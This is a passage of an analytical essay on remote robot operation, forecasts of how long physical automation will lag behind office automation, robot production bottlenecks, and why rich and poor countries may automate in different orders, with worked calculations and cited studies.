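Ports and mines have used remote operation for years. At a container terminal that opened in Rotterdam in 2015, quay crane operators sit in a control room instead of a cab. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks in north-western Australia from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. In both industries the machines are so expensive that a few operators add little to the total cost.

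### How many operators would 1,000 posts need?

An employer who filled 1,000 posts with robots that were remotely controlled all the time would need 1,000 operators at a time, assuming the robots worked at human speed. If each robot needed help only 5% of the time, the employer would need 50 operators on average (1,000 × 0.05). But calls for help would come at random, so more than 50 robots would need help at once almost half the time.

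If robots get stuck independently, the number needing help has an average of *Np* and a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of robots and *p* is the share of time each needs help. For 1,000 robots that each need help 5% of the time, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.9. To have enough operators to help every stuck robot immediately 99% of the time, an employer needs roughly 2.3 standard deviations more than the average, or 67 operators.

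| Robots | Average number needing help | Operators needed | Margin over the average | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 300% | 5 |
| 100 | 5 | 11 | 120% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 67 | 34% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 551 | 10% | 18 |

A large fleet needs proportionally fewer spare operators because random peaks and lulls in the robots' need for help cancel out. A company with 10,000 robots gets more than three times as much out of each operator as a company with 20, which favours a few large control rooms over many small ones.

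These figures are optimistic if the 5% covers only the repair itself. If operators need 20 seconds to understand the scene before each 40-second fix, the average load rises from 50 to 75.

The calculation fails when many machines get stuck for the same reason. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for an answer.

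Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all because of the lights. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. *Reply Comments* (SFMTA, 2026), a filing by the city's transport agency, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo blocked its way. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline, mostly on hold.

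More operators would have solved only some of the problems. Some cars were blocking others, and Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. An operator cannot help a machine that is out of contact. Waymo has since given its cars information about blackouts so that they send fewer requests.

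### Operators train their replacements

Teleoperation produces the recordings that robots learn from. When an operator takes over, a computer can record the camera footage, what the robot was about to do and what the person did instead. Developers train the model on these corrections, then install the new version on every robot. Corrections are especially useful because they come from situations in which the model fails. They can show how to recover a dropped can, for example, which smooth demonstrations don't include.

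Some people operate robots mainly to produce such recordings. Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee (The Spokesman-Review, *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, 2026). Near Shenzhen, workers at the startup IO-AI Tech control humanoids meant for factories and shops (*Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*).

Corrections from paid work are cheaper because customers cover part of the cost, but they cover few tasks. Telexistence estimates that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If robots failed on 4% of them, 300 such shops would produce about 12,000 corrections a day. At a minute each, that is 200 hours of recordings a day, or about eight years' worth annually. This is far less than Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap, and almost all of it would show people handling drinks. It could make a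 robot nearly autonomous at restocking without teaching it other tasks in the shop, such as repairing the refrigerator.

As robots improve, each one needs less work from operators. If the share of time that robots need help falls from 5% to 1%, a fleet of 1,000 needs 18 operators instead of 67. Operators keep their jobs only if the fleet grows about as fast as the need for help falls.

AI could also replace remote operators. Advising a self-driving car about a closed road is cognitive work, even though the car then moves. Operators who give such advice may therefore lose their jobs sooner than those who guide a robot's gripper, which takes fast, continuous control.

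### Why teleoperation is still rare

Millions of people would operate robots for low wages, yet hardly any do so outside training centres and a few specialised industries. This suggests that today's robots need better hardware as well as more intelligence, because a human operator can already supply the intelligence.

Low speed cannot fully explain why companies have not replaced more on-site workers with remote operators. An employer could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour with four robots that cost $30,000 each and work at a quarter of human speed. Four operators at $2 an hour, slightly more than the Manila staff earn, would cost $8 an hour, so the employer would save $22 an hour. The robots would pay for themselves in about 5,500 hours, or 32 weeks of work around the clock. If robots could do most manual jobs at that speed without breaking down, many companies would already be buying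 them to replace workers this way.

*Request for Startups* by verbine argues that robotics companies have neglected remote operation, waiting for autonomy when they could put remotely operated robots to work now. The argument has some merit, because cheap humanoids are new and businesses have had little time to find uses for them. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid from Unitree.

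Telexistence has grown slowly even though it built its business around remote operators. It began equipping shops in 2022, aiming for 300, and by late 2025 had reached a little over 300 of Japan's roughly 56,000 convenience stores. A likely reason is that a shop with a robot that only restocks drinks still needs somebody to clean, receive deliveries and deal with customers, and that person can often restock the drinks too.

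The rarity of teleoperation is therefore good evidence that full remote control will not replace on-site workers in most workplaces soon. It is weaker evidence about machines that need only occasional help, because Waymo already runs a large fleet with a small remote staff.

### Who can stop the work

Remote operators are few, but a small number of them can disrupt many places at once. In the example of 1,000 robots, if 17 of the 67 operators were absent, the remaining 50 would only match the average load, so calls would pile up. Shop assistants would have to organise in hundreds of separate shops to have the same effect.

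Employers can prepare for slowdowns and strikes by remote staff. The letters from Aurora and the taxi companies show that they watch these workers closely. Waymo bans personal phones from the operations floor, logs every interaction and measures how long agents take, so it would soon notice an agent who deliberately worked slowly. It also has two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines, and its system automatically sends work elsewhere if one of them goes down. A strike would be certain to work only if it spread across both countries.

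Employers could also break a strike at home by using operators abroad, who would not have to cross a picket line. These operators have no vote in the country where their robots work, and would probably sympathize less with its strikers than local workers would. But that country's ruler cannot easily arrest or conscript them, and their own government could order them to stop. Senator Markey has raised national security concerns about overseas operators, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After the San Francisco blackout, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked Waymo how it could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

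A ruler who feared foreign interference would probably keep operators inside the country for essential work, as armies do with most drone crews. That would leave the leverage with a small group of hand-picked citizens. Workers on site would keep some leverage too, because operators cannot do everything remotely. During the blackout, for example, people had to retrieve the cars in up to 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops.

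## How long will physical automation lag behind?

Remotely controlled robots will not do most manual jobs soon, so the length of the gap depends mainly on how long it takes researchers to make robots skilled enough to work alone, manufacturers to build enough of them, and employers to put them to work. A robot that can wire a house in a laboratory will not reduce electricians' leverage until builders use many of them.

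Published forecasts seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different delays. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would be able to do various things, so their survey covers only skill. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, models one part of that delay, the computing power that physical work requires. Binder and Forethought assume skilled robots exist and estimate how fast they could multiply. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, make the same assumption but examine factories and parts. Cotra and Lee forecast an outcome that requires skilled robots, the computing power to run them, and the factories and parts to build them in large numbers. Their dates also include the wait for AI to improve, which comes before the lag between office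 and physical work.

### When might robots have the skill?

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, which the survey covered in a separate question, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

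Both questions cover physical work, so the 69 years between the answers don't measure how long manual jobs will outlast office jobs. Occupations are made up of tasks, as plumbing includes fitting pipes, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues call the difference surprising and suspect that the wording caused it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. In that case, part of the 69 years would be relevant to the lag between office and physical automation, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

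The researchers also named occupations that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Many of the people behind the 2116 forecast evidently did not have manual trades such as plumbing in mind.

Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For "every task", the first method put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The first survey in the series also found a large difference between tasks and occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 50% date for all occupations was 122 years away, much later than for all tasks. *Artificial General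 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, attributes this difference to framing. But it misquotes the definition for tasks as doing "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, which makes the two milestones look less alike than they were.

The researchers surveyed also forecast when machines would be able to do individual tasks. They expected machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, write a good machine-learning paper in 19, prove publishable theorems in 22 and solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. They therefore expected a skilled manual task to be automated before advanced mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), but robots still struggled to connect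 the cables inside a PC.

Todd found the same kind of error in 18 months of AI forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also predicted too much too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

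Faster progress in office AI lengthens the gap between office and physical automation, unless it also brings robots forward by as much. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known forecasters' dates for a milestone close to the start of that gap. Several of them, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus, moved their dates later during 2025, but every forecaster who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière released a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, which should eventually allow a similar comparison for the end of the gap.

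### An 81-year gap from one assumption

In Bara's model, machines can take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. They can take over a kind of work once *Q* exceeds *αL*, where *Q* is the world's computing power, *L* is the hours of work to replace, and *α* is the amount of computation that replaces one hour. Bara sets *L* at a billion hours a year, and *α* at 10¹⁴ operations for cognitive work and 10²¹ for physical work. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. It therefore has to grow tenfold to reach the cognitive threshold and 100-million-fold to reach the physical one.

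The time between the two dates is ln(*α*ₚ/*α*꜀)/*g*, where *α*ₚ and *α*꜀ are the amounts of computation needed for an hour of physical and cognitive work, and *g* is the growth rate, 0.2. Each tenfold increase in *α*ₚ adds 11.5 years to the gap, and each tenfold decrease removes 11.5 years. The 81-year gap comes entirely from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. The ranges Bara cites allow ratios from 100 to ten million, so the example uses the highest possible ratio.

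Growth matters as much. If chips and algorithms improve at the rates Forethought estimates, the cost of a given amount of machine thinking halves every eight months, so the gap shrinks even if nobody spends more on computing.

| Computation for an hour of physical work, relative to cognitive work | Gap if computing power grows 22% a year | Gap if costs halve every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million times (Bara's example) | 81 years | 16 years |
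| 100,000 times | 58 years | 11 years |
| 100 times | 23 years | 4 years |

Bara's figure for physical work also looks too high, because the human brain controls a body very well with far less computing power. Spread over an hour, 10²¹ operations come to about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ a second, which is 28 to 2,800 times Erdil's estimate for the whole brain.

The dates are even less reliable than the gap between them. Bara puts the world's AI capacity at 10²² operations per second in the introduction but at 10²² per year in the example, which is about 30 million times lower. If the example used the higher figure and nothing else changed, cognitive work would already be automatable and physical work would follow in about six years. The model also leaves out training data, robot hands and mechanical wear, which probably limit robots more than computing power does. Its more durable result is that if machines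 could never do some essential physical task, the people who did it would keep a share of the economy's income however much computing power grew.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Once robots are skilled enough, they can help build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought call the resulting growth an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

The first is AI-directed human labour, which needs only cognitive advances and so could begin before robots are ready. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch the job and tell them what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output per worker could roughly double as average workers approached the level of the best, that better-run firms could triple output, and that former office workers could double the manual workforce. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which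 Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

That figure looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Doubling the number of bricklayers also does little without more bricks and scaffolding. But even a threefold rise in output would be enormous, and it wouldn't require any new robots.

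In the second stage, fully autonomous factories make robots and the machines that make robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double about once a year, whereas the latest doubling took six years. Their first method starts from American manufacturers, which own physical capital worth about twice their annual output. If all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might make that two to four times faster. The second method, which they trust less, starts from how quickly a humanoid could earn back its own cost, which they put at about five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories would be needed as well as robots, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

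Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. If robots followed that pattern, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. Even if this series continued forever, it would add up to only six years, so growth would hit some physical limit before then.

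The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things, including copies of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. If they are right, this stage matters greatly for the world's future but hardly affects the length of the gap, which would normally have closed before the stage began.

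### Binder's calculation

Binder also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but by tracing purchases across the whole American economy. The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries and show, for example, how much aluminium smelters spend on electricity and ore. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

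Binder first removes human labour from each industry and adds the robots and computer chips that would replace it to the industry's required equipment. Binder then assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces beyond what it uses up, and shifts towards the mix of industries that grows fastest. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum growth rate of such an economy.

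A one-industry version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose that making $1 of goods a year uses up 40 cents of materials and energy and requires 75 cents' worth of machines, buildings and robots, a tenth of which wears out each year. Replacing what wears out takes another 7.5 cents, which leaves 52.5 cents. If all of that goes into new capital, the capital stock grows at a rate of 70% a year (0.525/0.75), and output doubles in about a year. In symbols, *g* = (1 − *a* − *dk*)/*k*, where *a* is the share of output used up as materials and energy, *k* is the capital needed per dollar of annual output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

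Today's economy grows far more slowly than a robot economy could because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without more workers to staff them. If robots removed that limit and owners reinvested half of output, Binder finds that production would double every 20 months. With construction time included, the fastest-growing economy would still double in well under two years, though giving up fossil fuels would bring that closer to two years. A tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips would have little effect on the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output.

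The calculation assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology. Methods designed for robots should be faster, so the result is conservative in that respect. But Binder is optimistic about skill, assuming an AI that can already do all the physical work of mining, construction and manufacturing. The figures for each of the 402 industries also average over many products, so they can't show a shortage of one specialised part.

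The economy would also need a different mix of industries before it could grow at its fastest. Binder uses a simpler model with 71 sectors to estimate what would happen if the necessary AI arrived today. Total production would take several years to double, because the country has many restaurants and shops but few robots or machine tools. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and factories might hire more people during the boom. Manual workers could therefore gain bargaining power at the start of the build-out, shortly before robots began to reduce it.

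Automating office work alone would have a much smaller effect on growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates cognitive work. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, fast enough to double in about five years. Binder measures physical output instead of GDP, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

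The similar results from Binder and Forethought are weaker confirmation than they appear, because both estimates rest largely on the same idea and on the same country's accounts. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the method they trust more, which compares output with capital.

### What today's factories could build

Denain and Rivière, the Epoch AI researchers who graded robots' abilities, start from the factories and suppliers that exist now.

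| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, and at that pace it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Growth may already be slowing a little. Counterpoint forecasts just over 50,000 shipments in 2026, which would mean production had roughly tripled in a year instead of quadrupling.

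They then imagine that robots become able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. Past emergencies show how industry might respond. American production of fighter planes grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with wartime funding. If robot production sped up as much as in these cases, factories would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

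A closer look at the supply chain lowers that estimate. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Staffing is less of a problem because 40,000 to 120,000 people could run all of them.

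The scarcest parts are speed reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any.

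Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold under extreme demand. They conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that robots acquire the skill by the end of 2027, so they are not forecasts.

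More dexterous hands would worsen the shortage of reducers. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if most of the industry copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. At today's supply, that would cut the number of robots that can be built each year from 500,000 to fewer than 170,000. Manufacturers may therefore have to choose between building more robots and giving them better hands. If Binder is right about simple grippers, they will build more robots with less dexterous hands.

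However, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers direct the expansion and that robots don't help build robots. If Forethought's first stage came early, factories where AI directs human workers could exceed these figures.

### Eight million robots and two billion workers

Suppose humanoid production grows steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the top of the plausible range. The world would then have about 8 million humanoids. A robot that worked 20 hours every day at human speed would do 3.5 times as much as a person on a 40-hour week, so the humanoids could do the work of about 27 million full-time workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that billions of people do physical work. If the number is two billion, the robots would do a little over 1% of the work. At a quarter of human speed, they would do only about 0.3%.

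Matching half of those two billion workers would take roughly 290 million robots, or a little over five more doublings. The world would reach that number in early 2036 with one doubling a year, or in 2041 with one every two years. If production stayed at 10 million a year and robots lasted five years, there would never be more than 50 million of them. The estimate leaves out robotic arms, driverless vehicles and purpose-built machines, which would do some of the work with fewer scarce parts.

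So even if robots acquired every manual skill at the end of 2027, most manual workers would keep their jobs for roughly another eight to 13 years. Lee similarly expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics must therefore be about when such a prototype will exist.

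### Cotra's 10 years and Lee's 50

Lee's estimate also covers some of the third delay, putting the robots to work, and he bases it on machines he has reported on. Six years before his discussion with Cotra, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that thin profits and maintenance costs held it back. A decade ago, Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

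Binder is less worried about slow adoption, arguing that a robot worker would fit into a firm more like a new employee than a new technology. That seems plausible for a robot that needs no special tools or layout, but most robots doing paid work in 2026 do need them. Office AI gives some support to those who expect slow adoption. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Robots also have to be built, delivered and repaired, so their effects are likely to lag further behind their abilities than those of office AI.

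Cotra and Lee forecast when AI systems might become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Self-sufficiency is harder to reach than the end of the gap between office and physical automation in one respect, because machines would have to do every essential job, including the rare repairs that people still do in highly automated plants. It is easier in another, because the AI would need only its own mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks millions of robots would be enough, and they could exist while most of the world's cooks and builders still had jobs. Her date is only partly a forecast about robotics, because she also allows for a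 superintelligent AI that invents tiny self-copying machines and doesn't need ordinary robots.

Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra gives no figure, but she expects companies to automate physical and cognitive work in parallel, which implies a shorter gap.

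Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would settle the question. Cotra would look for better robot hands and rising production. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose quickly while their cost and repair bills fell. The evidence from 2026 is mixed by those tests, since shipments rose quickly but few of the robots went to factories or warehouses. Cotra also wants someone to count the people AI still depends on and track how fast that number falls. She guesses it is tens of millions today.

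The three delays can overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the gap. Manufacturers are already expanding production before robots are skilled enough to do the work, and a software update could later improve many of the machines they have sold. The delays also matter less at any one site than they do worldwide. Matching half of all manual workers would take hundreds of millions of robots, but several hundred lashers were enough to close the port of Rotterdam, and a few hundred robots that could do their job would have kept it open. Employers and governments will probably send scarce robots first to the places where a strike would do them the most harm, so the workers with the most leverage could lose it years before most manual workers are replaced.

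## Will rich and poor countries automate in the same order?

Most countries will probably automate office work before manual work, but the gap is likely to be longer in poor countries than in rich ones. Employers usually buy robots to save on wages, which vary tenfold or more between countries. Low wages make both kinds of automation less attractive, but they delay robots for longer because AI software is getting cheaper faster than machines are.

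A firm in Nairobi pays about as much to use an AI model as a firm in New York, because both send their requests to the same few providers. Suppose the AI can do half an hour of a clerk's work for $1. An employer who pays clerks $30 an hour saves $14, and one who pays $3 an hour saves 50 cents. If the AI cost $2, the first employer would still save $13, but the second would lose 50 cents. The price may soon fall, though. Binder argues that even if the first AI able to do all cognitive work costs as much as human workers, it will cost a fraction of that within a year.

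A robot needs software too, but its owner must also buy the machine, often with borrowed money, and repair it. Most of these costs don't fall with local wages. Mechanics are cheaper in a poor country, but imported parts and loans usually cost more.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Excluding running costs, the payback time in weeks is *T* = *C*/(*Hsw*), where *C* is the robot's price, *H* is the hours it works each week, *s* is its speed as a share of a person's, and *w* is the hourly wage it replaces. Binder's $30,000 robot, working around the clock at human speed, pays for itself in about six weeks at $30 an hour and about 60 weeks at $3 an hour.

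With running costs of *m* a week, the formula becomes *T* = *C*/(*Hsw* − *m*). Suppose the robot works 20 hours a day and costs $200 a week to run, including $120 for repairs, about $60 for interest at 10% a year, and $20 for electricity and a data connection. These figures are assumptions, and they leave out installation.

| Wage replaced | Robot's speed | Payback, no running costs or downtime | Payback with both |
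|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour | Human speed | 6 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| $30 an hour | A quarter of human speed | 24 weeks | 35 weeks |
| $3 an hour | Human speed | 60 weeks | 136 weeks |
| $3 an hour | A quarter of human speed | 238 weeks | Never |

Running costs hardly matter where wages are high, but where wages are low they can determine whether a robot is worth using. In the last row, the robot does $105 worth of work a week and costs $200 a week to run, so its owner would lose money even if the robot were free.

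Over a five-year life, the robot's price and running costs come to about $2.25 for each hour of work at human speed. At a quarter of that speed, the same amount of work costs $9, so the robot saves money only where wages are above $9 an hour. Slow robots therefore save money in rich countries first, and as robots get faster, they become worthwhile in countries with lower wages.

How fast costs fall matters as much as their level. If the cost of machine thinking halves every eight months, as Forethought estimates, an AI that just undercuts a $30 clerk will undercut a $3 clerk about 27 months later. For robots, Forethought's guess is a doubling every one to four years. If robot costs halve at the same rate, the equivalent delay would be three to 13 years. Low wages would then lengthen the gap between automating office work and automating physical work by one to 11 years.

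A robot could also take a factory job from a poor country without being installed there. If a clothing firm in Ohio could get an hour of sewing from a robot for $2.25, it would have little reason to import from a country where the work cost $2 an hour plus shipping. Robots cannot yet sew most clothes, so for now this mainly threatens makers of rigid goods.

### Where companies have bought robots

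The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. Most of these robots are fixed arms, not general-purpose machines like the one in the example, but the figures show where companies have found robots worth buying. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), an article in Swedish, gives the densities for 2025, and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives the number of robots factories installed that year.

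| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 |
| Germany | 469 | Under 25,000 |
| Japan | 452 | 36,200 |
| United States | 323 | 38,500 |
| China | 193 | 354,000 |
| World | 152 | Over 600,000 |

High-wage countries fill the top of the ranking, with Singapore second at 873 robots per 10,000 workers. The United States and Mexico are a useful comparison because their car plants serve the same market and often belong to the same companies. In 2024 the United States had 307 robots per 10,000 workers and Mexico had 62, according to IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. But wages can't explain everything, because American wages are higher than Korean ones and Korea has more than three times the density. Korea specialises in electronics and cars, the two industries that buy the most robots. Even in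 Korea, factories employ about nine people for every robot.

China's rank in robot density depends heavily on the estimate of how many workers it has. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third. After China's statistics bureau updated its employment data, IFR ranked the country 22nd for 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers, and it rose to 19th in 2025. Korea's density apparently fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when its factories installed 30,000 robots. That drop also looks more like a change in the statistics than a loss of robots.

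Even the lower figure is high for a middle-income country. It puts China's robot density at 60% of America's, although American wages are several times higher. The same figure implies that China, with roughly two million robots in 2024, had about 120 million manufacturing workers. Matching Germany's density would therefore take about 5.6 million robots, more than now operate worldwide.

Part of the reason is government policy. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robots at the centre of Chinese industry, and IFR's president credits an earlier strategy for the country's success. IFR is a trade body, so it has reason to praise governments that promote its members' products. China also has other advantages. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers provided 55%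 of the robots installed there in 2025, so buyers have many local firms competing to sell and repair robots. Chinese electronics factories alone installed 96,400 robots, more than twice as many as all American industry.

India has low wages but lacks those advantages. Its factories installed almost 10,500 robots in 2025, about one for every 34 installed in China. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes a forecast that robot shipments to India will grow by 12.5% a year through 2030. At that rate, India would install about 19,000 robots in 2030, roughly a twentieth of what China installed in 2025.

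### Ageing and the shortage of manual workers

Countries also buy more robots when they run short of people of the right age for factory work. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) uses a rule much like the payback formula, in which a firm automates a task when *W*/*A* is greater than *P*. Here *W* is the wage, *A* is the worker's productivity relative to the machine's, and *P* is the cost of using the machine. People aged up to about 55 do most manual production work. As a population ages, these workers become scarce and their wages rise, so *W*/*A* exceeds *P* for more tasks.

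Acemoglu and Restrepo compared ageing with the growth in robots per worker across countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. A rise of ten percentage points was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three per thousand over the period. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the variation between countries. If the United States had aged like Germany, the difference in robot adoption between them would have been half as large.

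Robots might conceivably have caused the ageing, for example by discouraging young people from immigrating. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots cannot have changed, and found much the same result. They also cite a study of American farms that lost access to Mexican seasonal workers (braceros). The farms bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that machines could pick. A rich country that admits more young migrants may therefore automate more slowly than its age structure would suggest.

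Ageing had no such effect on the use of computers. If the same is true of AI, an ageing population brings forward physical automation but not cognitive automation, which shortens the gap between the two. But the data end in 2014, long before software could do a clerk's job, and a shortage of clerks might now encourage office automation as a shortage of welders encouraged physical automation then.

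### Whose office jobs are exposed

A country's mix of jobs determines how much office work there is to automate. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) estimates exposure to generative AI in 135 countries, using an index of nearly 30,000 tasks. The index combines ratings by 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modelling. It measures whether AI could technically do the tasks, not job losses.

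About 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI to some degree, compared with 15% in low-income countries. The gap is proportionally larger for jobs that AI might take over rather than assist with. These make up 17% of women's jobs and 11% of men's in high-income countries, but less than 3% of either in low-income countries. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that 14.2% of jobs are at risk in high-income countries and 4.5% in all others.

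Poor countries are less exposed mainly because fewer of their people work in offices. Their office workers are almost as exposed as those in rich countries. Among college graduates, exposure is 32.5% in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones. Gmyrek and colleagues also found that workers whose jobs AI might take over, who are mostly clerical, usually have internet access even in poor countries, while many of the shop assistants and drivers whom AI could help lack it. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop assistants are online. Poor countries may therefore lose clerical jobs, which have historically been one of the main ways for women to enter paid employment, before they gain much productivity.

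Gmyrek and colleagues think such estimates overstate AI's effect on poor countries, because the index treats people with the same job title as doing the same work everywhere. In skills surveys from 46 countries, workers in developing countries reported doing much less analytical work than workers in the same occupations elsewhere. This is good evidence that AI would add less to their output, but weaker evidence that their jobs are safe, since copying figures from a form is easier to automate than analysing them.

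### Offices that work for foreign clients

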